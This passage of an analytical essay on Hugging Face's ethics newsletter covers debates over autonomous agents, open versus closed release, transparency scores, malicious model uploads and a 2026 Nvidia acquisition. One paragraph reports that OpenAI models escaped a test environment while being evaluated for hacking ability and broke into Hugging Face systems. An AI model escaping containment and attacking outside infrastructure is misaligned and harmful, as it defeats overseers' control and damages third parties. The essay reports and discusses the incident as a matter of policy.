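The following month, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) turned the recommendation into an academic paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under fourteen values. Risks to safety, security and privacy grew with autonomy. Both benefits and risks grew with autonomy for assistance, efficiency and relevance. Some problems, such as a language model's tendency to produce false information, existed at every level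 of autonomy, and more autonomy could make them worse.

The paper reviewed other people's claims. It ran no experiment and did not try to measure how quickly the risks rise. Its most vivid evidence is from 1980, when US computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The case shows why human checks matter, but those computers were nowhere near the top of the five-level scale, and they were dangerous because of the weapons that people might have launched in response.

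Rising risk alone also doesn't show that nobody should build the most autonomous systems, because the benefits might rise faster. Mitchell and colleagues said they had found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, yet they also listed benefits that grow with each level. They could reply that a semi-autonomous agent already provides most of these benefits, and that full autonomy adds little except the loss of control. The whole argument depends on this point, which they mostly asserted without showing it.

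Mitchell and colleagues did answer some opposing views. Some researchers think building complete agents would help people understand human intelligence. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would help with climate change and hunger and make people richer. Mitchell and colleagues replied that if anyone builds such a system, humans should still keep some control over it. They also considered the idea that strong AI could compensate for human irrationality, but they took it from an interview with Alex Garland, the director of *Ex Machina*, when it surely has better defenders.

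The definition of full autonomy is a more serious problem. Whether an agent writes code is only a rough guide to how much control people have lost. An agent that writes programs inside a sealed environment may do very little damage, while a multi-step agent with a company's bank details can do a lot without writing any code. The paper partly dealt with this by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, a coding agent inside firm limits is only semi-autonomous. This makes the recommendation easier to defend, but the recommendation then forbids much less than the table suggests.

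The difference matters because Hugging Face itself offers smolagents, a free library for building agents. The company's *Agents on the Hub* advertises a "unique kind of agent" that writes its actions in Python code, and issue 7 adapted its scale from a blog post about smolagents. Read literally, the last row of the issue's table describes something the company helps people build. The narrower definition mostly avoids this conflict, since the example in the documentation names the code libraries and the single search tool that the agent is to use. In a March 2025 opinion article for MIT Technology Review, the same four authors as issue 7 presented smolagents as a safer approach because it offers sandboxes and lets outsiders verify that people have appropriate control.

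Issue 7 recommends open development because outsiders can check how agents behave. This is a real advantage, but anyone who downloads an open-source library can also remove the limits that keep an agent semi-autonomous. A closed lab can at least cut off a customer who does this through its service. Issue 7 does not say how its recommendation would work for software that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

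Agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, so developers have not followed the broad version of the recommendation. Governments have begun to ask about the risks. NIST issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January, and Hugging Face replied in February.

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into part of its infrastructure, though it found no evidence that they had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Carey (2026) reported in *OpenAI/Hugging Face Aftermath* that the models had escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities.

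This is very close to what issue 7 warned about. It also weakens the defence of smolagents, at least for the most capable models, because the containment itself failed. It is less clear that the recommendation would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was trying to find out how dangerous its models were, which seems hard to do without letting them write and run code somewhere. The incident seems to support better containment more than it supports a ban.

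### How staff compared the company with closed labs

Despite this history, issues 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 contain no sustained comparison with OpenAI. In issue 4, the regulars studied DALL-E 2, but they also relied on OpenAI's findings about data filtering and credited Anthropic for its red-teaming prompts. Issue 7 includes a warning about "a few powerful organizations" controlling the development of agents, without naming any.

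Solaiman's February 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, allows a more careful comparison by describing six levels of access. A developer can keep a system fully closed, release it in stages, let people use it on a website, let programmers build on it through an interface, offer it for download, or open it fully, including its data and code. Solaiman had worked at OpenAI on the staged release of the language model GPT-2, and OpenAI's systems fall at several points on this scale. The paper treats the choice as a trade-off, since closed release concentrates power and open release makes risks harder to control. "Closed lab" therefore describes how a company releases most of its models, though it can release others differently.

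The filings criticize companies more directly. Jernite and Solaiman told the NTIA that companies' attempts to fix discrimination in their products had proved unreliable without outside scrutiny, and linked to a news story about bias in DALL-E 2. But they acknowledged that closed release has an advantage, because a company that runs a model as a service can limit how much each user generates, which makes it harder to mass-produce disinformation.

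Delangue went further and named competitors in his testimony, citing a Stanford study that scored developers against a draft of the EU AI Act. Anthropic was among those that scored below 25%, while "Hugging Face's BigScience" was the only one above 75%. The comparison flatters Hugging Face because BigScience was a research project with no commercial product to protect, so it had much less reason to keep secrets. Delangue conceded that open systems can attract malicious users. A later summary of an interview, POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, is less cautious. It presents his view as being that open-source AI is safe, and necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power.

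By 2025 some of the company's ethicists were writing in similar terms. In September, Hugging Face published a post by Pistilli with the subtitle "Why AI Safety Needs Community, Not Corporate Control". It discusses how to protect people who treat chatbots as companions while leaving them to make their own decisions. In October, an article in the team's catalogue proposed open-source models that respect privacy, and stronger regulation, to stop companies from turning intimate conversations into advertising data. The privacy argument is good, because people who run a model on their own computer need not send their conversations to anyone. The safety argument is weaker, because the team's own INTIMA benchmark had found in August that open models also put engagement first.

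That same month, OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, and Luccioni praised them for using less energy per query than other open models, including some of similar size. She credited technical choices such as a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The release fell well short of fully open because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, but anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and measure the electricity they use. For models that companies keep on their own servers, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies disclose, and in September Luccioni found those figures too incomplete and inconsistent to compare.

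## How did outside observers judge it?

Outsiders have written a great deal about Hugging Face and a fair amount about its staff's research, but almost nothing about the newsletter. Its regular contributors hoped for citations, and Issue 3 ends with a ready-made reference and a DOI, the permanent identifier academic publishers give to papers. No outside paper seems to discuss that issue at length, and no press review of any issue has turned up. Academic databases index blog posts badly, so some reference lists probably include the newsletter.

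The closest thing to independent notice of the newsletter is a link that Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, saved in May 2023, apparently without adding a comment. It led to Hugging Face's ethics page, which links to several issues. Hugging Face staff spread some of the same ideas further in their own articles and papers, but those aren't independent judgments.

The lack of public replies doesn't mean the newsletter was bad, and some discussion may have happened where searches don't reach. Hugging Face invited readers of the ethics page to join an ethics channel on Discord, a chat service, and called their feedback "invaluable". But the regulars thought people should work out values together, project by project, so the lack of public replies matters more for their newsletter than it would for a product blog.

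### Uptake of the research

The bias research did reach the press. In March 2023, Melissa Heikkilä covered the Stable Bias project's tools for MIT Technology Review in *These new tools let you see for yourself how biased AI image models are*. Hugging Face lists the headline on its ethics page, near the newsletter issues, but the article came out three months before issue 4, so it counts only as coverage of the tools and the study.

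Heikkilä reported that DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". In doing so, Heikkilä turned the study's clusters of similar images into firm race and gender labels, which the researchers had deliberately avoided. The simplification is understandable in a news story, but it leaves out the main idea of the method.

The team's work on energy drew at least as much attention. That December Heikkilä reported on a study by Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, under a headline that compared making one image with charging a phone. The comparison applied to the least efficient image generator they tested, and the final version of the study lowered the estimate to about half a charge. Issue 6 of the newsletter, published the following June, was about data quality instead, so some of the team's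 best-known work reached the public without much help from the newsletter.

### Scores for transparency

Outsiders have also graded Hugging Face as a model developer. In October 2023, a Stanford-led group including Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored one leading model from each of ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its limits and risks; and what happens after release, such as usage policies and effects on users. The researchers based the scores on public information and let the developers contest them.

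BLOOMZ, a version of the BigScience language model trained to follow instructions, scored 53. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, and Meta's Llama 2 scored highest, at 54. The five-point gap between BLOOMZ and GPT-4 is much smaller than the usual contrast between open and closed AI would suggest. The choice of indicators may partly explain this. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models, objected that the index favoured companies with a commercial product to document. People who release downloadable weights usually can't find out how many others use them, or where, so they lose points that a company running a service could earn by publishing its records.

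The second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in May 2024, relied on information that developers supplied. StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode project, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, scored 85, the highest of the 14 models assessed. OpenAI scored 49. The third edition, in December 2025, did not score Hugging Face. The average score fell from 58 to 40, but the researchers had also changed the indicators, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

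These are good results for Hugging Face, but they cover two research collaborations and reveal little about the Hub. Someone choosing among its millions of uploads can't assume that other developers disclose as much, and the studies of model cards suggest that most don't.

### Does open AI spread power?

Issue 3 relies on the claim that open development "decentralizes power". Several scholars have disputed claims of this kind, though they were usually addressing the industry rather than the newsletter.

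David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of the argument in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accepted that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system, but argued that a few large companies control much of the data, labour and computing power needed to build a competitive model from scratch. Even people who only adapt an open model tend to use these companies' chips and clouds. The companies can also benefit when outsiders improve their tools for free and get used to building on them.

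Hugging Face's business fits this description fairly well. In February 2023 it announced a long-term partnership with Amazon's cloud division, making it easier to move models from the Hub into Amazon's paid services. That August, Amazon, Google and Nvidia were among its investors. Depending on the firms that hold most of the power doesn't mean the company was insincere about spreading it.

This is a strong argument that openness is not enough, but a weaker one against openness itself, because open weights give outsiders some power they would otherwise lack. Stable Bias tested a known version of Stable Diffusion, but could not confirm which version of DALL-E 2 it was testing.

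Another criticism concerns data. *Beyond Bias and Compliance* (2023) says Hugging Face and Cohere, another AI company, assume that open systems will attract wider participation and so come to match community norms better. It objects that this openness stopped at models and their outputs, even though data has the largest effect on how a model behaves. It singles out data labelling, in which people decide what counts as a correct example. The objection was a little unfair to Hugging Face, whose staff had helped to build a public search tool for BigScience's training data. But it came over a year before the regulars themselves turned to data in issue 6.

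In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) studied how communities form around open models. They described how models become obsolete and how some communities move on while others persist. They concluded that governance suffers where no robust community exists, and therefore doubted that the principles of open-source software carry over to AI.

This poses a difficulty for ethical openness. The regulars called the community the most important part of Hugging Face, and their moderation process starts with users noticing a problem and owners responding. Traditional open-source projects often have maintainers who look after the same code for years. But if people drop a model when a better one appears, nobody may be left to update its card or answer a report, even though the weights are still available.

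Hugging Face staff have conceded part of the case. In *Democratization of AI, Open Source, and AI Auditing*, a post about a panel in Berlin, they acknowledged that open models don't automatically make AI more accessible, since many people lack the equipment or knowledge to run them. They still defended openness because it lets researchers study models in depth and invent ways to reduce their risks. They also pointed out that much current misuse happens through easy-to-use chat interfaces. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats open models as the main source of harm, but most people use AI through chat interfaces, so the amount of misuse there doesn't show which kind of release is riskier per user.

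### Harmful and unsafe uploads

Models are harder to police than pictures, because a model can contain objectionable material and also work as a tool with no fixed purpose. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that the Hub held more than 5,000 models made to generate images of real people. Users had moved them there after Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned such models that May. Many were made to generate images of female celebrities, and people had used models of this kind to make sexual images without consent.

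A policy against non-consensual sexual content doesn't settle what to do with a model that imitates a named person. Its page may have no sexual pictures, and its owner can say that it is for portraits. Hugging Face can wait for evidence of misuse, which happens mostly on other people's computers, or treat an unauthorised likeness as enough reason for removal. The newsletter's emphasis on consent favours removal. The outside criticism seems right here. The company reportedly told AI Forensics that prompts and outputs are difficult to screen, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because checking whether a model exists to imitate a named person doesn't require access to anyone's prompts.

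Security researchers have found a different danger in the model files themselves. Many use pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can store instructions as well as numbers. Loading the file can run those instructions, so trying a model may give a stranger control of the user's computer. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the Hub with harmful code, including one that opened a remote connection to the user's machine. Some may have been researchers' experiments. Hugging Face was already scanning for such files, but it marked them as unsafe and left them available for download.

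A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, described two malicious models that the scanner had missed. The attackers had used an unusual form of compression and placed their code at the start of a damaged file. The damage caused the scanner to fail, but a computer loading the file would run the code before reaching the damaged part. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them and improved the scanner.

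The company's better answer to unsafe files is safetensors, a file format it developed to store a model's numbers without executable code. For people who use it, the format removes the cause of the problem, which no scanner can do. The company paid for an outside security audit of the format and published the result in 2023. Its record on unsafe files is therefore noticeably better than its record on models of real people, perhaps because engineers can define the first problem more precisely.

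### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September, Jensen Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang wrote that Delangue had approached him. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees. By then the Hub had more than 18 million users and three million models, and Nvidia was its largest contributor of open models and data.

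Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' promises, lists three commitments from Nvidia's securities filing that day: the Hub will stay an open platform, people will be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and other companies' chips will remain supported. Huang separately promised that nobody will need Nvidia's computing power to build on the Hub or deploy models through it. Inside the Suits attributes this promise to Huang's personal account, but it also appears in the announcement on Nvidia's blog.

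Putting a promise in a securities filing makes it more serious, since investors may have a claim if a company misleads them. The Hub's users are in a weaker position. Huang did not say how long the promises would hold and named no outside body to enforce them. The promises also leave Nvidia room to support rival chips while giving its own better documentation, cheaper computing time or a more convenient default setting.

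The Register, a technology news site, called on regulators to block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, according to *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It compared the purchase to a carmaker buying both the main channel for distributing fuel and the main system for training mechanics. Hugging Face had been a sort of neutral party in AI, and about a year earlier it had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. According to the article's headline, Huang replied that he would have preferred the company to stay independent but there were other bidders.

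Delangue presented the sale as a way to grow to more than 100 million users. He also gave a security argument, after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to 虎嗅网, he thinks closed models can't provide an effective defence, and that defenders will far outnumber attackers only if everyone has equal access to AI through open weights. But Hugging Face was already distributing open weights, so this doesn't explain why a chipmaker should own it. The stronger argument for that is money and infrastructure.

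The US Justice Department has been asking about Nvidia's deal to acquire Hugging Face since at least October. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the Hub to hurt rivals. A longer investigation into Nvidia's conduct was already under way. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, wrote that by 29 October the department had announced neither a formal challenge nor a "second request", the demand for detailed information that begins an in-depth merger review.

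Huang's resignation on 11 November soon put the promises to an unexpected test. Huang had actively defended open models, so the departure made Nvidia's strategy less certain, and Delangue publicly reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI, as Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. The episode did not change the commitments in the September filing, but it showed how much confidence in them had depended on one person.

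On 4 December the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The article adds that the Hub would remain independent and would not favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips, which is a stronger commitment than only supporting them. Two days later, with the purchase still in process, Delangue appeared on American television. According to the title of the clip that accompanies CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), he likened the Nvidia scandal to a smear campaign. He may be right, but this is a strange position for the head of a neutral platform before the sale has closed.

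Part of issue 3's argument still holds after the sale, because people who have downloaded a model can go on studying and changing it, whoever owns the Hub. But the moderation powers that the issue describes belong to the host. That has always been one private company, and after the sale it would be a much larger one that also sells the chips and publishes competing models. In 2022 Delangue had warned about leaving control of machine learning with a few players, and issue 7 repeated the concern for agents. The promises in September cover access and hardware but don't mention the ethics staff, who publish energy ratings for AI models and would be working for a company that profits when people buy more computing power.
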